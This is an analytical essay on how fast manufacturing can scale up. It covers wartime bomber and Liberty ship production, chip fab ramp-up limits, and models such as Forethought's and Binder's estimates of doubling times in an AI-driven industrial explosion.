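Ford broke ground at Willow Run in April 1941, and the first B-24 flew from the plant in September 1942, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *Video Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*. Business Insider dates the first take-off to 15 May 1942. The earlier date may refer to a trial aircraft and the later one to regular production. The first output therefore came 13 or 17 months after ground-breaking.

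Ford's Willow Run plant was supposed to make one bomber an hour, but it completed only 56 in all of 1942 and 37 in January 1943, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. It reached its target in April 1944, when it produced 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, according to the Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*. That was three years after ground-breaking and about two years after the first flight. Time's *Production Fact Fancy*, written early in the US build-up, had predicted that new plants for aircraft parts and engines would need 12 to 18 months to reach quantity production.

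Once the plant was working, output grew about 12-fold from January 1943 to April 1944, doubling roughly every four months. The April total may include kits of parts that other companies assembled, so the true growth rate may have been a little lower.

Engineering caused much of the early delay. Ford found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft and that some contradicted each other, because skilled workers had filled in the gaps by hand. It redrew the whole plane, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000. Its engineers also divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, as The Henry Ford describes, so that inexperienced workers could each learn a small part of the job.

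The government then kept changing the design. Ford had replaced the soft metal dies common in the aircraft industry with hard steel ones, which were more precise and lasted longer, but changing a part could require altering its die and the assembly line. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, reports that Ford got into production later than most other manufacturers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Companies that started with slower methods delivered planes sooner. Ford's approach brought benefits only in 1944 and 1945, and the government cut its orders just as the company was preparing to make 650 bombers a month.

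The air forces let factories build a standard plane, then had design changes made elsewhere. During the war they used 28 modification centres in the United States, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. Workers there added guns, armour, radios and fuel tanks, sometimes spending hundreds of hours on a single plane, so a bomber that left the factory was not always ready to fight. According to *The Production Record*, making more of these changes on the factory line before 1944 would have caused unacceptable delays.

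### The Liberty ships

The Liberty ship, a simple freighter, was also based on an existing design. In September 1940 British shipbuilders brought the plans for its predecessor to the United States, according to Invention and Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*. A Baltimore shipyard launched the first Liberty ship a year later and delivered it at the end of December 1941. Workers at a yard in Richmond, California, finished some ships before the yard itself was complete.

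The usual bottleneck was the slipway, where workers assembled the hull. Yards built ships in rounds, with one ship on each slipway. Between the first and tenth rounds, the average time on the slipway fell by 80%, according to Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3*. That implies a cut of about 38% each time the number of rounds doubled. Oregon Shipbuilding, the fastest yard, was down to 17 days per round in mid-1943.

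These times exclude a lot of work, because yards built large sections elsewhere beforehand and finished fitting out each ship after its launch. The *Robert E. Peary* was on the slipway for less than five days in a propaganda exercise that depended on extensive prefabrication. Moving work off the slipway let a yard launch more ships, but it reduced total labour by less than it cut time on the slipway.

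Economists have often used the Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing, in which workers and managers get more productive as they gain experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found records of the yards' investment in equipment and showed that including them changes the estimated learning rate. His earlier draft, Thompson (1997), looks at Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker rose together with equipment per worker. Some of the gain credited to experience therefore probably came from equipment.

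Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of their productivity gains at the expense of quality, measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. The steel could become brittle in cold water, and a crack in a welded hull could spread from one plate to the next. Shipyards could not see this fault at launch. An AI system might have predicted it from good data on the steel, but without that data the system would have needed tests in the cold or reports from ships at sea.

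### More workers or better methods?

Aircraft output gives a rough way to separate the effect of adding workers from that of raising output per worker. According to *The Production Record*, the United States made 45 times as much military aircraft by weight in 1944 as in 1940, doubling output about every nine months. The workforce grew perhaps 16-fold and factory floor space perhaps 12-fold, so output per worker rose about 2.8-fold. Of the five and a half doublings, about four came from extra workers and about one and a half from higher output per worker.

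*The Production Record* nevertheless concludes that new production techniques mattered most. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the industry could hardly have used so many new workers without those techniques. Before the war, skilled mechanics built each plane from the floor up and adjusted parts as they went. Companies probably could never have trained enough people to do that, but assembly lines divided the work into tasks that newcomers could learn quickly.

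Labour hours per plane kept falling after the lines were running. Consolidated's San Diego plant needed 24,800 hours for a B-24 in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the hours for a B-17 from 35,400 to 18,600.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from experience, because the government gave more orders to plants that it expected to do well. A plant might have made more planes because it was becoming more productive, rather than the other way round. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) addresses this problem by using changes in demand caused by military strategy. If the air forces wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, for example, demand at a bomber plant rose for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

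Ilzetzki finds that each extra 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent at the average plant, after allowing for how intensively it used its equipment. If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling demand would raise productivity by about 26%. The effect was 60–100% larger at plants already running close to capacity. These plants seem to have switched to assembly lines more often. They also sent more work to outside suppliers and did better at limiting absences. His data cover standard planes before modification, so they leave out work done at the modification centres.

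Plants under less pressure could have adopted many of the same methods but had less reason to, which suggests that some of the wartime gain could have come earlier. Superhuman engineering might find such improvements before a shortage forces firms to look for them.

### What AI could add to urgency

Wartime spending and urgency could supply buildings, machines and workers, but experienced managers and engineers remained scarce. The five leading US airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to expand and organise management was one of the main limits on the speed of the expansion. AI systems could fill many of these management and engineering jobs at once, even without robots. They could also have redrawn the B-24 for Ford and worked out the effects of each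 design change much faster, although workers would still have had to alter the dies.

Better methods alone would not have replaced the extra workers. If AI had introduced the methods of 1944 in 1940, and the workforce had grown as it did, output might at first have been up to 2.8 times its actual level. That advantage would have shrunk as the industry's actual methods improved, and disappeared by 1944. To raise peak output, AI would have needed better methods than those of 1944 or more labour, such as capable robots.

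Robot production could grow faster or slower than wartime production did. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table, so companies might invest more and solve bottlenecks faster. But wartime governments could close car production lines and give the factories to weapons makers, which private companies can't do. Aircraft purchases alone reached about 10% of the pre-war US economy, according to Ilzetzki, and the industry grew partly by drawing workers and suppliers away from other production.

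Most of these cases also skip the early stages of scale-up. The B-24 and the freighter existed before mass production began, shells were a familiar product, and German chemists had already developed the main type of synthetic rubber. The B-29 bomber is a better comparison for a new product. The US government ordered it in quantity before it had flown, and flight tests led to about 900 design changes before large-scale production. It first flew in September 1942 and entered combat in June 1944, 21 months later. Even then it was unfinished. *The Production Record* says that the plane was in effect service-tested in combat, and one modification centre in Birmingham, Alabama, used most of its 8,000 to 9,000 workers to fix and adapt B-29s.

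## Is factory ramp-up a hard floor?

The B-29 took 21 months to get from its first flight to combat, even with almost unlimited money. Sceptics about fast industrial growth conclude from delays like this that manufacturing has a floor that no engineering can lower. People use "floor" for three different claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

### Three meanings of a floor

A minimum delay is the shortest time between deciding to make something and getting the first output. A growth limit is the fastest rate at which output can rise afterwards. A time floor is the shortest time a single process can take, such as the time concrete takes to harden.

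A distillery that matures its whisky for 12 years has a time floor of 12 years, and a new distillery has a slightly longer minimum delay. But maturing doesn't limit how fast output can grow. If the distillery doubles the number of casks it fills every year, its sales can also double every year, starting 12 years later. A fishery, by contrast, can land its first catch within a day but can't double its catch every year, because the fish don't breed fast enough.

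A long construction time delays a fab's output but doesn't by itself limit how fast the number of fabs can grow. If a fab takes three years to build, and companies start ten this year, 20 next year and 40 the year after, then openings will also double each year, starting three years from now, provided there are enough builders and machines. A long process does limit growth when the product is needed to make more of itself, as with robots that build robots.

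C.C. Wei of TSMC said that a new fab takes at least two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with no shortcuts, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家看對手 建廠沒捷徑*. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) estimated that Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas would take five to ten years. Wei was discussing competition from Intel and Tesla, so he had reason to stress the difficulty. TSMC had moved up mass production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers urged it to, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. TSMC had therefore chosen at least some of the delay in its original schedule.

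### A fab engineer's case against fast growth

An engineer who develops AI models for manufacturing at a Samsung fab in the United States makes a more detailed sceptical case. He considers AI that could do all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. His baseline is a forecast by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI (2025), that advanced-chip capacity will grow by about 14% a year from 2024 to 2028. He expects such AI to raise this growth rate by 20–30% over the next two to three years, and thinks capable humanoid robots would not change the result much.

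| Scenario | Growth per year | Doubling time, years | Capacity after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI forecast | 14% | 5.3 | 1.48 times |
| With AI, low estimate | 16.8% | 4.5 | 1.59 times |
| With AI, high estimate | 18.2% | 4.1 | 1.65 times |

On these figures, AI would add only 8–11% to capacity after three years.

He accepts that AI could do the engineering, and thinks it might complete some of this work 100 to 1,000 times faster. He also expects it to help find defects, plan construction and train technicians. But fabs would still have to wait for EUV machines, whose makers depend on specialised suppliers. They would also have to run wafers to find out what goes wrong, which has usually taken makers of the most advanced chips one to two years. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab runs 1,000 wafers a day. Finally, concrete has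 to harden, crews can't install equipment until the structure is finished, and new machines need weeks or months of test running.

On robots, he argues that advanced fabs have already automated almost everything except maintenance and repair. A humanoid that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before trusting it. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%. He also doesn't think the shortage of technicians is a serious constraint, since entry-level courses take eight to ten weeks and a full technician's degree takes two years. TSMC's trouble finding people to install equipment in Arizona suggests that the shortage can matter more than he thinks, at least for a first fab. He also says little about robots that could help suppliers build more lithography machines.

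The engineer is 70–80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks and much less confident in his assumptions about AI. He calls the 20–30% figure ultimately a guess, and notes that companies keep much of the relevant data secret. He lists five developments that would change his mind:

- simulations that predict yield without running wafers;
- ASML going from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years;
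- concrete that reaches full strength in hours;
- a new way to print chip patterns that avoids EUV and is quick to scale up;
- past cases in which automation removed the need for repeated physical trials.

### How many lithography machines?

The engineer gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 per quarter in one place and about 65 per year in another. The yearly figure is correct for 2026, when ASML expects to have capacity for about 65 low-NA machines. It sold 48 EUV machines, low-NA and high-NA combined, in all of 2025, according to *Financial performance* in its annual report. The quarterly figure probably comes from sales of all lithography machines, since ASML sold 66 new ones in the third quarter of 2025. The difference matters because 65 per quarter would be 260 a year, already more than the 200 that would change the engineer's mind.

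The supply of EUV machines limits growth, but ASML has been able to increase it. Its sales of low-NA machines rose only from 42 in 2024 to 44 in 2025, but since demand jumped it has been looking into making about 110 in 2028. Going from 65 to 200 by then would require growth of about 75% a year, so ordinary engineering won't meet the engineer's test, though making 110 would achieve about a third of that increase.

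Wafer capacity depends on all the machines fabs have installed, not just those sold that year. If fabs start 2026 with 300 EUV machines and add 65, 85 and 110 over three years, the total grows by 22–24% a year. Newer machines are also faster, though newer chips offset some or all of that gain by needing more EUV steps per wafer. Either way, ASML's plan seems compatible with faster growth than 18.2%, even without superhuman engineering.

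The 14% baseline is also an average of years with very different growth rates. SEMI expected capacity to rise 18%, from 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 1.16 million in 2026, which is about as much as the engineer's high estimate with AI. Growth would then have slowed to about 10% a year until 2028. SEMI published this forecast in June 2025, before the latest expansion plans, so the baseline is probably too low by now. The engineer's estimate of the relative uplift from AI could still be right. If growth without AI were 20%, that uplift would raise it to 24–26%.

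A larger problem is that most of his reasons concern minimum delays, while his conclusion is about growth. This hardly matters over two or three years, because a fab started today would produce few wafers in that time. But his question is about the next decade, when companies could start many fabs at once and ASML's suppliers could build more of the equipment that now limits them. He also counts wafers, not useful computing, so his estimate leaves out better chip designs that get more from each wafer.

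### Do the limits give way to intelligence?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four steps: researchers invent an AI method, developers turn it into a product, firms decide to use the product, and its use spreads through society. The last step may require new laws, habits and ways of organising firms, and it is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

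The early steps also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from how people use their products. *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of the essay, cites Waymo's self-driving cars, which go back about 20 years. Narayanan has also cited factory electrification. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory, which took decades. Superhuman engineering could presumably have designed the new layout at the start, but owners would still have had to pay for new buildings and machines.

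*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, says that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a more capable AI would not remove them. But part of the floor is a recommendation, as the words "should be" show. A government that wanted factories sooner could relax some of those limits, as Shanghai did for Tesla's permits.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts from similar limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* but expects much faster change. He lists five limits on intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity that makes outcomes unpredictable, human rules and habits, and physical laws. All five apply to a fab, because wafers take weeks to process, nobody has data on a new process, steps interact unpredictably, permits take time, and atoms have a fixed size.

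Amodei thinks that these limits are strong at first, but that AI systems will find ways around most of them over time, except physical laws. For example, a system that has to wait for animal experiments might develop a cell test to replace them. In biology, he expects 50–100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence, and each takes time. He treats this as a constant delay that still allows a great deal of parallel work, so he accepts a minimum delay but doesn't infer a low growth limit from it.

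Neither view rests on measurements of factory ramp-up. Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, and it depends on his claim that a few major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology. A new way to measure faults inside a wafer might have a similar effect in a fab. But after the first year, yield rises mostly through many small gains, so one discovery might help less than it would in biology.

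Both views have critics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. By the same reasoning, a slow start in factories would not prove that later growth must be slow. In the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader complains that the AI systems Amodei considers are faster than top humans but not radically smarter. Amodei's essay anticipates this in a footnote, where he expects factors other than intelligence to limit even smarter systems. The strength of those limits depends on the process, so the engineer's examples are best considered separately.

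### Concrete

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, at a rate set by the mix and the temperature. By convention, engineers measure a mix's specified strength at 28 days. Ordinary concrete typically has about two thirds of that strength after a week, and it keeps getting stronger after 28 days. Builders can start the next stage as soon as the concrete can carry the next load.

Other materials shorten the wait further. Road and airport crews use rapid-setting cements that can carry traffic within hours, so one of the engineer's five conditions is already nearly met for some uses. A builder can also order concrete parts already hardened at a factory, or bolt together a steel frame. These methods need no new technology and, apart from assembly, no capable robots.

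However, rapid-setting cement costs more and leaves crews less time to place it. It also releases its heat quickly, which can crack the thick slabs that protect a fab from vibration. A floor must also be dry enough before crews can apply a sealed coating. Builders' rule of thumb is about a month of drying per 25 mm of thickness, or six months for a 150 mm slab, although moisture barriers can shorten this.

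Concrete can fail if it is loaded too early. In 1978, workers at Willow Island, West Virginia, hung scaffolding from a section of a cooling tower that they had poured only a day earlier. The concrete gave way, and 51 people died. Builders can now use sensors in the concrete to estimate its strength from its temperature history, so they can shorten the wait without guessing.

The possible saving is small in any case. A 28-day wait is about 3% of the 32 months that TSMC's Kumamoto fab took, and even five in a row would be about 14%.

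### Wafer processing

Much of the eight weeks of processing in Kalir and Rozen's example probably comes from how fabs handle wafers rather than from the chemistry. Fabs normally move wafers in carriers of up to 25, but many machines process one wafer at a time. If a step takes two minutes per wafer, a full carrier stays at the machine for 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of those minutes waiting. Over 600 such steps, a full carrier would need about 21 days, while a wafer moving alone would need 20 hours.

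A fab could therefore send a few test wafers through much faster by using smaller batches. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, plans to process wafers one at a time throughout its fab, partly to get results sooner. Some steps would still take hours. Wafers in a furnace need a certain time at a certain temperature, and growing a film faster can make it rougher. Replacing such a step with a quicker one would mean developing and testing a new process.

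Smaller batches also make machines spend more time loading and changing settings, which matters when EUV machines cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and are in high demand. The sceptical engineer's point about volume is harder to avoid. If a fault affects one wafer in 10,000, a trial of 25 wafers has a 0.25% chance of including it, however quickly the wafers get through the fab. A fab that runs 1,000 wafers a day would encounter the fault about once every ten days.

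A fault that appears about once every ten days in one fab would appear about once a day across ten fabs running the same process. Parallel production could therefore reveal rare faults sooner, but only if there are enough machines for ten fabs. A shortage of machines would then limit growth and also lengthen the time needed to make a new process reliable.

### Burn-in

Burn-in means running new units so that the weak ones fail before anybody depends on them. Chipmakers may heat chips and raise their voltage for some hours, while a fab may run a new machine for weeks. The time needed depends on how weak parts fail and on how many later failures the firm chooses to accept.

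Suppose some new machines contain a weak part that fails at a constant rate, after 100 hours on average. A 100-hour burn-in catches 63% of the weak parts, 300 hours catches 95%, and 600 hours catches 99.8%. Extending the burn-in from 300 to 600 hours delays every machine by more than 12 days to catch about one more weak part in 20.

Engineers can avoid much of this delay without accepting more failures. A supplier can test pumps and power supplies in parallel before assembly. The fab can make trial wafers during burn-in, since it needs them for commissioning anyway. AI could also check sensor readings for signs of weakness, though it would need records of earlier failures to learn from.

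Another option is to install spare parts. If a machine needs only one of its two pumps, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing in the first month, the chance of a stoppage falls to 0.25%. But a second pump of the same design may share the first one's fault, and no fab keeps a spare for every EUV machine it uses. A pump that fails in production may also contaminate wafers that have been in the fab for months. A firm that expects such losses would be right to test for longer, even with superhuman engineers.

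### Long-term reliability tests

A maker that promises ten years of service can't wait ten years before selling the product. In a common test for chips, engineers run 231 of them from three batches at 125°C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and the chips pass only if none fail. If 1% of such chips would fail within the period the test represents, a sample this size would include at least one failure about 90% of the time.

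Heat speeds up many kinds of ageing. A standard formula gives the acceleration as

exp[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where the temperatures are in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. E, the activation energy, describes how strongly a particular kind of failure responds to heat. The table assumes normal use at 55°C.

| Activation energy, eV | Acceleration at 125°C | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours |
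|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 times | 1.4 years |
| 0.7 | 78 times | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 | about 500 times | 57 years |

Engineers often assume an activation energy of 0.7 eV. If that is right, a test at 150°C would provide the same evidence in about 300 hours as 1,000 hours at 125°C, so the six weeks are partly a convention. But if the real figure for some fault is 0.4 eV, a chip that passes 1,000 hours at 125°C may still fail in its second year. Too much heat can also cause failures that would never occur in normal use, and some kinds of damage are worse in the cold. The length of the wait depends a lot on how well engineers understand how a product fails. Superhuman engineering could improve that understanding, especially for familiar materials.

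Testing more units helps with some faults but not others. If units fail at random at a constant rate, 2,310 chips tested for 100 hours provide as much evidence as 231 tested for 1,000. But if a bearing wears out after two years, a million bearings tested for a month may all pass. Engineers can speed up the wear by running the bearings faster or under a heavier load, but they then have to know how speed and load affect bearing life.

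Accelerated tests also miss some faults. In January 2011, Intel stopped shipping a new support chip for PCs, which had passed qualification, because a transistor could degrade over time and disable some disk connections. Intel estimated that repairs and replacements would cost about $700 million. Other faults take years to appear. In 2023, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney disclosed that contaminated metal powder in parts made between 2015 and 2021 could make them crack early. Its parent company took a charge of about $3 billion, and airlines had to ground hundreds of aircraft.

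Fast growth makes such discoveries worse. If output doubles every six months and a fault appears only after two years of use, about 94% of all units ever made are less than two years old, so nearly all units may have the fault without showing it yet. If output had been constant for ten years, 20% of units would be less than two years old.

A manufacturer can partly avoid this by wearing out its first units faster than the rest. A robot that works 24 hours a day does two years of eight-hour days in eight months, so the manufacturer can find worn joints in a few early robots before most customers do. This works less well for faults that depend on calendar time, such as corrosion.

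The maker could also accept less reliable products at first. A robot company could use its early robots in its own factories before the long tests end and replace gearboxes as they wear out, as long as a failure wouldn't injure anyone. But the replacements would use up scarce parts. If the number of robots doubled every year and their gearboxes lasted only a year, about half of all new gearboxes would go into old robots.

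## How much do scale-up lags slow an industrial explosion?

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical output once automated factories can build more automated factories. A delay at any step in this loop slows growth. Most researchers who have modelled an industrial explosion estimate that output would at first double about once a year. Many factories take longer than a year to build and start, so it is not obvious how output could double that quickly.

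### Forethought's three stages

In a 2025 estimate that they called a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and giving each person advice, which doesn't require capable robots. In the second, AI systems direct robots that do all the physical work, including making more robots. In the third, very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

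The Forethought note estimates that the first stage would raise physical output about tenfold, and its forum version says this could happen within a few years. The tenfold figure comes from three guesses. Bringing all workers close to the level of the best would double output, running all firms as well as the best would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these gives 12, which the note rounds to 10.

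The first two factors probably overlap, since a top firm owes some of its productivity to good workers. Damon Binder, whose growth model is described below, assumes a much smaller gain. In US statistics, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap. His measure counts labour, machines and materials as inputs. That seems right for a tenfold increase, because workers who produce ten times as much also need about ten times as much steel and power. Existing plants could supply some of the extra steel and power by running at night, but much of it would require new factories and power stations.

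In the second stage, Forethought expects the number of robots to double in about a year at first, and then faster as robots get cheaper to make. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. For the third stage, Forethought suggests doubling times of days or weeks as an upper limit on the speed of growth, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

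### Rebuilding the capital calculation

Forethought's main argument for a one-year doubling time compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If $1 billion of factories and machines can produce $1 billion of new equipment a year, it can replace itself in a year. If it produces only half as much, it needs two years. So the formula is

doubling time = value of physical capital / value produced per year.

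The summary table in Forethought's appendix inverts this ratio, although the text uses it correctly. The text also gives US manufacturing's 2022 output as $2.6 billion and its capital as $5.4 billion. These figures must be in trillions, because a single new fab can cost more than $10 billion and all private structures and equipment in the United States are worth about $27 trillion, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The wrong unit doesn't affect the ratio, which is 5.4/2.6, or about 2.1 years. The inverted formula would give less than six months.

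The calculation also leaves out compounding and wear, which partly offset each other. New machines can help build the next ones before the whole stock has doubled, so growth compounds. At 48% a year (2.6/5.4), the stock would double in 1.4 years. If 8% of the stock wears out and needs replacing each year, growth falls to 40% and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Forethought lowers its estimate from two years to one year or less mainly by assuming that AI would make the same capital two to four times as productive. It makes only a small correction for construction time, since very ambitious projects can finish a factory in under a year. But Tesla's Shanghai plant, the best-known example, took about 22 months to reach its planned output.

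A second calculation asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would earn back its price in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, their makers would need new factories just as fast, and the factory cost per robot would be about ten times as high. Doubling in five months would also mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then halve it because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers. They give this method less weight. The appendix concludes that initial doubling times would be "on the order of a few years", longer than the main text's estimate of about a year.

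Manufacturers also depend on mines, power stations and railways, whose capital the first calculation leaves out. A better estimate has to include the whole supply chain.

### Binder's input-output model

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, does this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of articles. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

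Binder combines the tables with data on the buildings and machines that each industry uses and how fast they wear out. Let x be a list of the yearly output of 398 industries. If nobody consumes anything, this output has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here Ax is the materials used up in production, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital needed for every industry to grow at the rate g. The model finds the mix of industries that allows the highest g. In that mix, construction makes up 19.5% of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery makes up 17.1%, compared with 1.1% today.

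The model assumes that capable robots and AI can do all the work but technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000, and one AI server replaces more than a hundred workers. Binder then adds complications one at a time. The table gives his growth rates for plants that run day and night except for maintenance, as in a wartime emergency, and for plants that never stop. The doubling time is ln 2/g, where g is the growth rate.

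| Included in the model | Growth rate, emergency operation | Doubling time, months | Growth rate, no stops | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 | 1.38 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 | 1.26 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 | 1.20 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.59 | 14 | 0.95 | 9 |
| Some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 | 0.57 | 15 |

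Lags add about two months to the doubling time, while consumption adds six to twelve months. The lags in this table average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders commit their materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to about a year of construction.

Longer lags slow growth surprisingly little. Without the extra mining and energy costs, the doubling time under emergency operation is 10.5 months with no lags. It rises to only 18 months if equipment takes six months on average to become useful and buildings take two years, which would mean about four years of construction.

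### The lag equation

A model with a single industry shows why. Let K be the stock of capital, k its yearly output per unit of capital, and τ the lag in years between producing new capital and being able to use it. All output goes into new capital, and nothing wears out. The capital that comes into use today is what the economy produced τ years ago, so

dK/dt = k × K(t − τ).

If capital grows steadily at the rate g, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gτ) when the economy produced those machines. Putting this into the equation gives

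g = k·exp(−gτ).

With k = 0.8 and a two-year lag, g is about 0.38 a year. Doubling k raises g to 0.54, while cutting the lag to six months instead raises it to 0.59. The table gives doubling times for these and other cases.

| Output per unit of capital (k) | Doubling time with no lag, months | With a 6-month lag | With a 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 22.1 |
| 1.6 | 5.2 | 8.5 | 15.4 |
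| 3.2 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| 6.4 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 8.7 |

With a two-year lag and k = 0.8, output doubles in 22 months, less time than any one investment takes to start producing. This is possible because the economy keeps starting more factories before the earlier ones open.

Cutting the lag from two years to six months is a fourfold change, so comparing it with a doubling of k isn't quite fair. Halving the lag to one year would give a growth rate of 0.49, less than the 0.54 from doubling k. Raising k by 1% raises growth by 1/(1 + gτ) percent, and cutting the lag by 1% raises it by gτ/(1 + gτ) percent. Shortening the lag therefore raises growth more than an equal percentage increase in productivity only when gτ is above 1, which means that the economy grows more than 2.7-fold during one lag. Rising productivity increases gτ and so moves the economy closer to that threshold.

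The equation also gives the lag needed to stop an industrial explosion. With k = 0.8, growth would fall below 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, if the average lag were a little over four years. Bringing growth down to 3% a year would take a lag of more than a century. Construction time alone therefore can't explain a forecast that a fully automated economy would grow at today's rates.

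### Getting there from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery, so it has to change first. Binder models this transition with a simpler 71-industry version of the tables. He keeps consumption at or above today's level and measures the economy's overall size by its energy production, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. The table gives his results, assuming that plants run day and night and investors put up to half of output into new capital.

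| Average lag on new capital | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 year | 5.8 | 8.4 |

Lags slow the first doubling much more than they slow steady-state growth. A one-year lag delays the first doubling by more than three years, probably because industries depend on one another to expand. A country that wants more power stations first needs more turbine factories, which need more machine tools, and each expansion has its own lag. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, since much of today's capital is housing or still supplies consumers.

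Past growth rates suggest the first doubling is plausible. China's electricity production grew by about 14.2% a year from 2004 to 2007, and South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13.2% a year at its peak, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems. Doubling energy output in 4.3 years would take growth of about 17% a year, only slightly faster than China achieved with human workers. The second doubling, in another 2.3 years, would take 35% a year, far above either country's rate.

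However, this model starts when capable robots already exist and firms know how to mass-produce them, so it leaves out the robots' own scale-up. It has more than 20 million robots working by about the fourth year. It also has only 71 industries and counts gearbox makers as part of a much larger machinery industry, so it could not show a shortage of gearboxes. On the other hand, firms may already have built many robots and power stations by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

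### Shorter lags and better methods

So far the model uses the production methods of 2017, which firms chose because workers were expensive and had to be on site. Binder then estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow with other methods that firms use now or used in the past.

Firms could save by removing things that exist only for people, such as offices and drivers' cabs, and by building cheaper machines that wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine made to last 30 years spends nearly all its life as a tiny part of a much larger stock, so the extra durability is mostly wasted. Firms could also return to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill might employ ten times as many workers as a modern one but need far less equipment per tonne, which would be worthwhile if robots were cheap.

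Binder also estimates how far AI with capable robots could shorten the lags. He removes all the time taken by permits and other rules, and assumes physical work goes at the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated. Some steps still need a minimum time, such as curing furnace linings, hardening concrete, conditioning catalysts and growing living cells. He also treats the time fabs need to raise their yields as a minimum. He cuts most production times to about a third, which would shorten a 90-day wafer cycle to 30 days. That seems achievable if fabs use smaller batches, though this would reduce the capacity of expensive machines.

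| Methods, with AI-shortened lags | Growth rate | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods without offices, cabs and similar items | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Also better management, shorter-lived machines and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 |
| Best methods from 1947 to 2017, without people's needs, with better management and shorter-lived machines | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 |

Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

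Parts of this estimate are weak. The upper figures in the last two rows depend on how much cheaper each kind of machine could be if it didn't have to last, and those numbers are an AI model's engineering guesses, unsupported by measurements. Removing all permit time is a political assumption. Binder also counts the time it takes to make a machine but not the time an order waits in a queue, so a large power transformer counts as three months although buyers may wait years. That is reasonable once an economy has expanded its transformer factories, but not in the first few years, when the queues would be longest.

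### Why new designs matter more later

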